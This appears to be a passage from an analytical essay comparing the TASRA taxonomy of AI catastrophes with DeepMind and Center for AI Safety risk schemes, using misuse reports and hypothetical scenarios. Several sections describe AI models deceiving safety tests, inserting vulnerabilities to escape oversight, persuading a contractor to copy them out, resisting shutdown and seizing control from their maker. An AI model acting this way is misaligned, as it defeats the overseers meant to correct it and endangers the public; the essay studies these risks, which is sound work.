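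An analyst should probably take the whole enterprise as the unit of analysis when describing how a company behaved, and the model when investigating a particular failure. At the enterprise level, the evidence about effort is mixed. In September, Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. This evidence doesn't change the type of catastrophe, but it does affect whether "indifference" is a fair word.

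Anthropic might reply that the world is safer with a cautious company at the frontier. Its February 2026 risk report discusses the benefits of operating there in a separate section from its threat ratings. Suppose a company expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if it closes and 15% if it continues. Continuing would reduce the danger, but the company's technology could still pose a substantial risk, so the classification would still be Type 4. TASRA's criteria cover whether the technology is risky, but not what would have happened without it.

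### The reward for not looking

Suppose two firms, Halden and Corvo, each release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Halden tested its model for months and correctly estimated the chance at 10%. Corvo ran no tests, and its managers sincerely believed the chance was 0.1% because nothing had gone wrong before.

If both models cause disasters, Halden's disaster is Type 4 because the firm expected a substantial risk. Corvo's is Type 3, assuming its managers expected a major effect and didn't consider a 0.1% risk substantial. Halden gets the worse label even though it looked for the risk and its model was no more dangerous than Corvo's.

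TASRA doesn't attach penalties to its types, but a regulator might. Imagine fines of $10 billion for a Type 4 disaster and $1 billion for Type 3:

| Firm | Actual chance of disaster | Type | Expected fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corvo, which didn't look | 10% | 3 | $100 million |
| Halden, which looked and released the model anyway | 10% | 4 | $1 billion |
| Halden, if it had first cut the risk to 4% | 4% | 4 | $400 million |
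| Halden, if it had first cut the risk to 1% | 1% | 4, if 1% is still substantial | $100 million |

Halden would have to cut the risk by nine-tenths to bring its expected fine down to Corvo's, and it would also have paid for the tests. Cutting the risk to 4% would prevent six disasters in every hundred such releases, yet Halden would still face four times Corvo's expected fine. It could avoid the fine altogether by withholding the model, so these penalties discourage testing only by firms that intend to release the model whatever they find.

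The harsher label for Halden has some justification, because it knowingly risked other people's lives. The Model Penal Code also treats conscious risk-taking as worse than carelessness. But TASRA considers only what Corvo believed at release and ignores Corvo's earlier decision not to find out the risk. Halden's 10% risk estimate is also useful in a way that Corvo's isn't, because outsiders who learn of it can object or prepare.

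Companies that search for problems tend to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and, in July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first scan had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A company that never looked would have had no incidents to disclose and less reason to raise its risk rating.

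### Asking what the creators should have known

One fix is to add a question wherever the creators failed to expect something. After a "no" to question 3, an analyst would ask whether a reasonably careful creator in the same position would have expected a substantial risk. This would split Type 3 into negligent and unlucky cases. A similar question would split Type 2, and the tree would still cover every case.

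The new question would catch Corvo, since a careful firm would have tested its model. It would also address more of Krueger's complaint and some of Bensinger's. Developers couldn't clear themselves by noticing that they don't feel reckless, and investigators would have to study what testing the AI could have revealed.

It wouldn't fully remove the reward for not looking, because the law generally treats negligence as less serious than recklessness, so Halden would still be judged more harshly than Corvo. To remove the reward fully, an analyst would have to treat releasing an untested model as a conscious risk in itself. Corvo's managers may not have known that the chance of disaster was 10%, but they knew they had no evidence that it was 0.1%. If they also knew that models this powerful can be dangerous, they arguably disregarded a substantial risk without estimating it. Under the related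 doctrine of willful blindness, criminal courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as though they knew, but this would not apply to managers who suspected nothing.

Anyone applying the test also has to decide what a careful developer would have known, which is hard because the science is young. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Häggström adds that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. A developer that skips a test everybody else runs is clearly careless, but it's much harder to judge one that ran all the usual tests, because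 those tests might not have worked.

Hindsight bias makes this harder, and the standard could also become too broad to be useful. After the heads of the leading laboratories signed a public letter about extinction, any frontier developer arguably should have known that advanced AI carries some risk of it. No frontier catastrophe involving a loss of control could then be classed as unlucky. It is more useful to ask what the tests available at the time would have shown about a particular harm from a particular model. Laws that refer to "foreseeable" risk, such as SB 53, need similar limits.

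### When taking the risk is wrong anyway

A "should have known" test would still put the careful laboratory, which released its model at 4%, in the same type as a developer that did nothing. To separate them, an analyst could apply the Code's other condition, whether the risk was justifiable. Häggström's essay addresses roughly this question, and its conclusion is unfavorable to careful laboratories.

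Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's then-pending decision on whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in that an AI model offers far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it also puts far more lives at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, and the taxi driver at least asked the passengers. Häggström thinks these differences together give OpenAI's Sam Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver's.

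Some risk must be acceptable, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest extinction risk a person would accept for continued AI development. He has put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a personal figure, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits and argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. By that standard, the laboratory that reduced the risk from 10% to 4% deserves credit for the work but still should not have released the model.

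Consent may not offer a simpler rule. Häggström doubts that the medical version can be extended to whole societies. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people, but without one, some people would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is a central issue.

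Häggström lists several reasons why companies continue despite knowing the danger, including commercial incentives, confidence that they can solve alignment in time, the belief that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and the conviction that humanity is better off if their own company builds it first. Häggström thinks these reasons explain the behavior but don't automatically excuse it.

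The last reason comes closest to a justification, because a company that actually lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15% is in a position somewhat like the surgeon's. The industry's history gives some reason to doubt such estimates. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. If each new company makes the others hurry or prompts someone to start another, its estimate of how much it lowers the risk has to include those effects.

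## Intended harm when the maker and the user differ

Types 5 and 6 cover creators who, unlike those in Type 4, intend to harm someone. Type 5 covers criminals, and Type 6 covers states.

### Why criminals and states get separate types

Critch and Russell wrote no stories about criminals because they thought it was easy to imagine people using AI to cause harm. They mention that someone could repurpose delivery drone software to carry explosives, or change a therapy program's goal to causing trauma.

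Their proposed defense relies on program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that it behaves the same way but is very hard to take apart. Suppose researchers want to release a program that describes photographs, but don't want people to use it to study or target individuals. They could add a simpler program that checks each photograph first and blocks any that shows a person, then obfuscate the two together so that a hacker would find it very hard to remove the check. In 2023 the obfuscation methods with a rigorous basis were still too slow to be practical.

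The same defense could stop states that have no strong AI laboratories. A more capable state can build its own model and leave out the check, which is a good reason to give states a separate type. For more capable states, Critch and Russell suggest using AI to reduce the incentives for war, for example by mediating treaties or helping rivals share control of a powerful system. They admit this may be unlikely to work. A mediator could also broker a deal that looks good to both sides but is bad for one of them, much as both parties to a bet expect to win.

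Enforcement differs too. Police can arrest a gang, but a government usually controls the police who would have to arrest its own officials.

### Lawful harm and hired hands

Type 6 covers war, civil war and law enforcement, where some of the harm is legal. An army may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, and police may lawfully lock people up. The tree has no question about legality, so a defensive war fought within the rules and a campaign to hunt down dissidents can both be Type 6. The word "criminal" in Type 5 doesn't have to mean illegal either. A company's deliberate use of AI to ruin its competitors could be Type 5 even in a country where this was legal.

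It can also be hard to tell whether someone is working for a state. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations that misused the company's Claude models. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of state backing, but as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that individual government employees or contractors can increasingly automate work that once required teams of analysts (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

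Question 5 is about whom the creators act for, so a contractor for a spy agency counts as a state actor. The client can be hard to identify. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that seemed to change its politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. On that evidence the answer to question 5 is "no", but it would become "yes" if the main customer turned out to be a government.

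A state program may also hide its purpose from its own staff. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. It makes more sense for question 4 to ask what the people in charge intended, because the answer would be "no" if it asked about most of the staff.

### When somebody else does the harm

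Question 4 is about the creators' intent, but most people who misuse an AI model didn't build it. Critch and Russell don't settle whose intent counts in these cases. In the tree, Type 5 involves criminals who "create AI" to do harm, but in its examples of the drone and the therapy program, someone other than the creator alters the product. They also list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2.

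In one of Critch and Russell's Type 2 stories, a social media company trains a program to write hate speech for testing its moderation tools. The text leaks, and people who want to incite hatred spread it around the world as "scientifically proven insults". Those people intend harm, but Critch and Russell classify the story by what the company expected, and it never expected the text to get out.

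An analyst can treat the person who adapts the model as the creator, classify the company and the user separately, or consider only the company. In one case from Anthropic's report, the classification depends heavily on which approach the analyst chooses.

An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to gig workers, who handled tasks such as video calls. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going. Some of these users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

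Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other laboratories whose models the studio was using.

The scheme was too small to fall under TASRA, so suppose it had reached the 50 million people the studio expected, and that the studio knew what it would do to them.

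#### Treating the adapter as the creator

If the technology is the network of apps, the studio created it. The studio meant to trick people out of their money and, as far as anyone knows, wasn't working for a state, so the case is Type 5. This reading fits Critch and Russell's examples and identifies who intended the harm, which a prosecutor needs to know. But the label doesn't show whether Anthropic could have prevented the scheme.

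It also requires a judgment about how much adapting counts as creating. Somebody who asks a chatbot for one fraudulent email has not created an AI. The opposite extreme is a case reported by Anthropic, in which a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered roughly 25 million SIM cards. It ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not switch it off. The consultant had clearly created something new. If the service meant to use it to harm people, such as political opponents, the case is Type 6.

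#### Classifying the company and the user separately

An analyst could instead classify the studio's apps and Anthropic's model separately. The apps are still Type 5. Anthropic expected Claude to have a major effect on society and did not intend harm, so the model's type depends on question 3. Anthropic had come across a similar but smaller dating scheme in 2025, which gave it reason to expect some romance fraud. The model is Type 4 if Anthropic expected a substantial risk of society-wide fraud, and Type 3 otherwise.

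This keeps both parties in view, and legal scholarship and research on incidents support it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides an AI system into five layers of human decisions: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's prompt and the oversight after release. Hilbert would grade each actor's responsibility by how specific its intent was and how foreseeable the result was. In the dating case, Anthropic trained the model and the studio deployed it, but the victims typed the prompts. "The user" could therefore mean either the studio or the victims, so it is safer to name the deployer.

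Hilbert's "intent" is also much broader than TASRA's. Question 4 is about intent to harm, and a company can intentionally choose what a model should optimize without intending to harm anyone.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to record providers and deployers separately for 9,001 AI incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, so it seems harder to establish who deployed a system than who supplied it. The incident databases also have their own conventions, and one lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta.

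The drawback of separate classification is that one disaster can have more than one type, so a count of disasters by type would include this one twice, or more often if several companies supplied models. The studio used models from different providers for different jobs, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also warns that one operation may involve several models.

#### Following the company alone

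In the most literal reading of the tree, the creators are whoever made the model. The dating case is then Type 3 or 4, depending on what Anthropic expected. It would be Type 2 if the company had released a research prototype and expected little to come of it. Under this reading, an analyst doesn't need to identify the criminals, who are often anonymous, and the classification concerns the party that can change the model's safeguards.

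But this reading leaves out the people who wanted the harm. Types 5 and 6 would cover only those who build their own AI, and a fraud that ruined millions could be classed with an honest design error. It also gives companies more reason not to look for misuse, because every threat report they publish is evidence that they foresaw the next case.

| Approach | Dating apps, if the harm had been large enough | Malian surveillance platform, if the service meant harm |
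| --- | --- | --- |
| The adapter is the creator | Type 5 | Type 6 |
| Company and adapter separately | Type 5 for the studio, Type 3 or 4 for Anthropic | Type 6 for the consultant and the service, Type 3 or 4 for Anthropic |
| The company alone | Type 3 or 4 | Type 3 or 4 |

Separate classification loses the least information, so it is probably the best default for an investigation, provided that any statistics count the harm only once. If a form allows only one type, the adapter's type is the better choice when the adapter built something new, as in both of these cases. This assumes that the adapter keeps control of the AI. A malicious project whose AI escapes its makers' control belongs with the misalignment scenarios.

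### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes the difference between maker and user in its classification. It sorts incidents into six mechanisms, of which only the first three are intentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
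| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users making hateful recordings in celebrities' cloned voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker compromises the system | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of its beneficiaries |
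| Failures of human oversight | People who should catch the errors don't | Staff who invalidated more than half of the English tests flagged by software that found 97% of recordings suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of where someone uses it | Starbucks scheduling software that left workers with unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann first examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database that CSET had already studied in depth, tracing the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. She derived the six mechanisms from recurring patterns in those events. The cases were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so she then tested the mechanisms on 200 incidents chosen at random.

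AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents, and most incidents were unintentional. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell from the available information whether somebody had built a harmful model (harm by design) or misused an ordinary one, so it was unclear whether the developer had wanted the harm. An analyst who considers only the company could not answer question 4 for any of these 48, but one who treats the adapter as the creator often could, since somebody meant harm either way.

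Hoffmann keeps the two mechanisms apart because they call for different remedies. A ban may work against an app built to do harm, but misuse of a mostly useful model calls for safeguards. By contrast, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia University, counts ill intent from either the builder or the user as intentional harm. That rule is easier to apply, but it doesn't show whether to stop the builder or the user.

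Attacks fit TASRA badly. Someone who sabotages a hospital's diagnostic system intends harm but can hardly be called its creator. If the hospital's supplier is treated as the creator, the label omits the intent to harm. Separate classification handles this better. Most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody, although attackers do get around chatbots' safeguards in practice, often to make misuse possible.

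CSET's scheme has no equivalent of TASRA's Type 4, willful indifference. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, but treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. X-corp, whose testing system set users against one another, would probably be classified under integration harm, as would companies that had no warning. The finding that most incidents are unintentional therefore partly reflects how the scheme treats borderline cases.

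Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Hoffmann bases this on examples of simple, single-purpose systems that did serious damage, not on a measured correlation. Such examples show that weak systems can be dangerous, but stronger systems could still be more dangerous. The report also predates the 2026 operations in which, according to Anthropic, AI let individuals run campaigns that would once have needed whole teams.

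The database relies on journalism, so it is skewed toward dramatic events, and Hoffmann suspects it underrepresents integration harm. It also misses harms that never happen as a single incident, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Critch and Russell's stories about the advice bot and the email helper describe such harms.

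## How scenarios called misalignment are reclassified

TASRA has no type for an AI that acts on its own goals. All five questions concern the people who made the technology, so catastrophes that other schemes group together as misalignment fall under Types 1 to 4, or under Types 5 and 6 if the makers meant harm. Critch and Russell discuss the dangers of deception and self-preservation under Type 3, where their stories feature companies that expected to do good. Those stories are Type 3 because of what the companies expected, and the same deceptive system would get a different type if its makers had expected something else.

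### Two schemes that look at the AI

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define four areas of risk by what the user, the AI and the developer know or want.

| Area | User | AI system | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Means to cause harm | No condition | Doesn't want the harm |
| Misalignment | No condition | "Knows" it is causing harm | Doesn't want the harm |
| Mistakes | Doesn't want the harm | Doesn't know it is causing harm | Doesn't want the harm |
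| Structural risks | Doesn't want the harm | Doesn't want the harm | Doesn't want the harm |

A structural risk also requires that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. The cause must work slowly enough that people would, in principle, have time to counteract it.

An AI's harmful behavior counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training and the designers would not endorse that reason. A loan program that rejects minority applicants because of a bias it picked up in training is misaligned, even though it has no plan or ambition. By contrast, a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. Since the reason for misaligned behavior is inside the system, an investigator could in principle find it by examining the model alone,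 but would need the company's emails to apply TASRA.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, an introduction from the Center for AI Safety, divide the danger into four sources:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it.
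- **Organizational risks:** accidents, leaks and thefts happen at the organizations that build AI, especially those that neglect safety research or suppress internal concerns.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems that pursue flawed or shifting goals, seek power or deceive.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the causes of risk as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, and cites Yampolskiy's matrix. Yampolskiy's examples of environmental causes were cosmic rays and extraterrestrial signals, but here the term refers to competitive pressure. Only the category of rogue AIs depends on what the AI is trying to do. Organizational risks depend on how the AI's makers behaved, so this scheme already includes some of what TASRA covers.

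Both schemes let a case have several labels. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one source of risk can contribute to another. For example, a company in a race might spend less on security, and its AI might then leak to someone malicious.

### Six scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Google DeepMind | Center for AI Safety | TASRA | Fact that fixes the TASRA type |
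| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model hides its aims from a careful laboratory | Misalignment | Rogue AI | Type 3 | The laboratory believed its safety tests |
| The laboratory releases the same model after internal warnings | Misalignment | Rogue AI and organizational risk | Type 4 | The managers expected a substantial risk |
| A model arranges its own release | Misalignment, plus misuse if it recruits a criminal | Rogue AI, plus organizational risk if security was lax | Type 2 | The laboratory expected the model to stay inside and have no major effect |
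| The Production Web | Structural | AI race | Type 1 | No single group was primarily accountable for the software |
| Gradual disempowerment | Structural | AI race | Type 1 | Many organizations built the AI that displaced people |
| A would-be dictator's AI turns on its maker | Misalignment | Malicious use and rogue AI | Type 5, or Type 6 if the maker acts for a government | The maker meant to harm people |

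Shah and colleagues cite Critch's 2021 post and the main paper on gradual disempowerment as examples of structural risk. The other entries come from applying the published definitions.

#### The model with hidden aims

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story called "Treacherous Turn" about a company that trains an AI to plan over long periods. The company knows that such systems can misbehave, so it runs many safety tests and retrains the model whenever it fails one. The model comes to understand that it is in training and learns to pass the tests, but the retraining doesn't remove its goal of self-preservation. After release it is very helpful, because it would otherwise be shut down. Once so many people depend on it that switching it off would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware and starts pursuing aims that humans would not approve of.

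Shah and colleagues explain how a hidden aim could arise. In one of their examples, a company rewards a coding system whenever its changes go live. The company wants good code, but the system learns to pursue deployment. While programmers check the work carefully, both aims earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favor one over the other. When the programmers come to trust the system and check less, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight.

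Under TASRA, the disaster in "Treacherous Turn" is Type 3, provided the company saw no substantial remaining risk. The company expected its system to be more capable than any other, which implies that it expected a major effect, and it believed its tests had shown the system to be safe.

The AI's deception affects the type only by changing what the company believes. If the model lies so badly that the company becomes alarmed but releases it anyway, the case is Type 4. A model that lies well is more dangerous, but the case can get a milder classification because the company is sincerely confident in the model.

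#### The same model after a warning

In an otherwise identical scenario, two researchers report a week before the launch that the model behaves differently when its inputs indicate that nobody is monitoring it. The managers read the report and take it seriously, but still launch on schedule.

The DeepMind label is still misalignment because the AI has the same goal as before and does the same damage. Hendrycks and colleagues would add organizational risk if the company suppressed the researchers' concerns. The TASRA type changes from 3 to 4 only because the managers believed the report.

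#### The model that lets itself out

A laboratory keeps a research prototype on isolated computers and has no plans to release it. The prototype persuades a contractor to copy it onto an outside server, and it spreads from there. TASRA classifies this, like other containment failures, as Type 2 if the laboratory was sure that nothing would get out. The label would be the same if the contractor had accidentally left a laptop containing the prototype on a train, because TASRA has no way to record that the model arranged the leak.

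The type also depends on the laboratory's plans for the model. If the laboratory had planned to launch the prototype publicly in the spring, it presumably expected the technology to have a major effect, so the answer to question 2 is "yes". An escape in January would then be Type 3 if the laboratory thought the model harmless, even though nobody had approved its release.

DeepMind's scheme classifies the case more by the contractor's motives than by the laboratory's plans. If the model fooled the contractor, the case is misalignment. If the contractor was a criminal who wanted to use the model for an attack, it is misalignment combined with misuse, which is Shah and colleagues' example of a mixed case.

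### Is the Production Web a case of misalignment?

Critch described the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* two years before TASRA. In the discussion that followed, several researchers doubted that the scenario differed from ordinary misalignment.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought that the companies' AI systems were not aligned with their individual owners' goals. Kosoy added that owners with aligned AIs could ask those AIs to work out how to cooperate. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also read the story as misalignment and asked how the shareholders could end up so badly off if every machine was working for them. He argued that an aligned company would automate and trade as fast as the others, but when oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into getting oxygen for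 its owners as it had put into building factories. He also argued that an aligned chief executive would surely explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board might already have given up those meetings. In Critch's account, an automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly at first, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The AI may warn the board that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. The companies drift further from what people want even though each AI has followed instructions.

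#### Almost aligned, a million times over

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. It comes in degrees, and Critch thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

or about 4 in 10^44, which is practically zero.

Critch didn't specify what the 0.9999 measures. One natural reading is that the AI makes a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of serving the owners. The result is then the chance that all of them do. On average, 100 of the million decisions would not serve the owners.

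Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the decisions are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. That is doubtful for a million decisions by copies of one model, because the copies probably share the same flaws. At the other extreme, if all the decisions succeed or fail together, there is a 99.99% chance that they all succeed and a 0.01% chance that they all fail. Also, the tiny figure is the chance that there are no bad decisions at all, but a company can survive 100 bad decisions if none is disastrous and somebody corrects them.

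The calculation fits Critch's story better as a description of drift. Suppose that each time a board loosens its oversight, the company keeps 99.99% of its remaining concern for human interests. After about 7,000 steps, half of that concern is gone, and after a million, almost none is left. This reading doesn't require independence, but it does require that every step reduce the concern and that nobody ever restore any of it. Christiano had no reason to grant that, since an aligned AI would help its owners notice the loss and reverse it.

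#### What they still disagreed about

Christiano disputed that Critch's automated chief executive was nearly aligned. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" when an AI keeps its board content from day to day while moving away from what the board really wants.

Christiano also doubted that competition would quickly erode human values. If people on average save 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, he estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the loss is closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his argument. People who spend some of their wealth on staying alive and living well would therefore not be displaced for a very long time.

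Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that the governments of the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China could force companies to slow down. By Shulman's figures, these countries produced roughly two-fifths of the world's output. Their governments would have a strong motive to force a slowdown if honest AI advisers told them that the current course would kill everyone. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance to two or more cultures each gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power.

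One commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned at first, and the main problem is the competition that makes boards skip it. If a check-in takes much of the effort that went into training the system, then alignment itself is the hard part. I find this the most useful suggestion in the discussion because it replaces an argument about a word with a question companies could answer by measuring how much work a check-in takes.

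Some of the dispute was about the word "misalignment". Critch eventually said that the production web as a whole was misaligned with human culture, while each part was aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it keep running. TASRA's 2023 version of the story also gives the companies a more believable goal than the 2021 version, in which they roughly maximized production. They now pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes the goal's origin clearer, but it doesn't explain why the shareholders can't get their money out.

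The Production Web is Type 1 regardless of who is right, because no single group was primarily accountable for it. Under the DeepMind classification, it is structural either way, since aligning one company's AI would not have saved anyone, but it is also a case of misalignment if Christiano is right.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Production Web at least ends with companies that people can't shut down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to seize power. David Krueger, a coauthor, had earlier objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.

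They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for too long without failing. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages, and companies lose the financial reason to care what those people want.

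The same could happen in politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens whose labor it no longer needs. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would spend their growing wealth influencing the state and public opinion. Organizations that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't.

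Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. An economy is aligned, in their usage, to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. It can therefore be misaligned even if every AI does what its designers intended, and they stress that aligning individual systems with their designers is not sufficient. Classifying every paper on "misalignment" as rogue AI would put this one in the wrong category.

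As with the Production Web, the case is Type 1 because many organizations built and adopted the technology. It would no longer be Type 1 if a single laboratory's model ran most of the economy, because that laboratory would then be accountable. If its managers had also read and believed the warnings about disempowerment, the harm would be Type 4.

The tree may not apply at all. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and shelter because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, which is plainly harm at the scale of a society. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own ends, but an analyst who counts only harms such as death and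 poverty would find nothing to classify.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in AI development would make gradual disempowerment less likely, but if it happened anyway, it would be classified the same way.

### The dictator who loses control

In the last scenario, a general secretly has a team train an AI to run a coup. The general plans to jail the opposition and shoot anyone who resists. The AI takes over the ministries as planned, then locks the general out. It uses the country's power plants and factories for its own purposes, and millions of people die.

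Under TASRA's criteria, a unified group made the technology, expected a major effect, foresaw a risk to society and meant to do harm. The case is Type 5 because the general was acting against the government. If a sitting president had ordered the same project through a government ministry, it would be Type 6. Both types are called "weaponization", which is a slightly odd name here because the weapon's owner could not use it.

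Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this kind of case. Someone with bad intentions might give an AI ambitious goals and little supervision to make it more effective, and so create perfect conditions for a power-seeking AI to emerge. Such a case counts as both malicious use and rogue AI. Under DeepMind's scheme, it is only misalignment, because misuse requires a user who goes against the developer's wishes, and here the general's own team is the developer. If the general had misused a commercial model instead, the case would be both misuse and misalignment.

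Rob Bensinger proposed a simpler rule in the discussion of Krueger's post. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to solve alignment, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the person's intent doesn't matter if they are completely unable to carry it out. The disaster will look much like any other accident.

That rule is sensible for a safety researcher, because the general's AI and the careful laboratory's AI might have gone wrong for the same technical reason, and the same research might have prevented both failures. It is less sensible for a security service, which could have prevented the first one by arresting the general.

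TASRA can also produce something like Bensinger's answer, depending on how the analyst describes the harm. If the harm is "an AI seized the factories and millions died", the general never expected it, so the answer to question 3 is "no" and the case falls under Type 3, like the Cynical Email Helper. A broader description, such as "armed seizure of the country", covers both the plan and the outcome, and puts the case under Type 5. The broader description seems better here because the general set out to do much the same thing to the same people.

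Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that efforts to prevent misalignment can conflict with efforts to prevent misuse. An AI that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims, and they think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They don't consider the conflict unavoidable, and they recommend good governance, robustness and methods of controlling AI to reduce the risk.

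With an aligned AI, the general's coup would have succeeded. TASRA would still classify it as Type 5, but it would fit none of DeepMind's four definitions, because each assumes that the developer doesn't want the harm. Shah and colleagues didn't claim to cover everything, but this is a large omission for anyone who worries about the people who build AI.

### When the user and the AI are both at fault

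The AI took the power that the general wanted, but in other cases the person and the AI both get what they want and everyone else is harmed. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI business strategist that will make the difference between a struggling business and a thriving one. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy gasoline vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be catastrophic in the long run.

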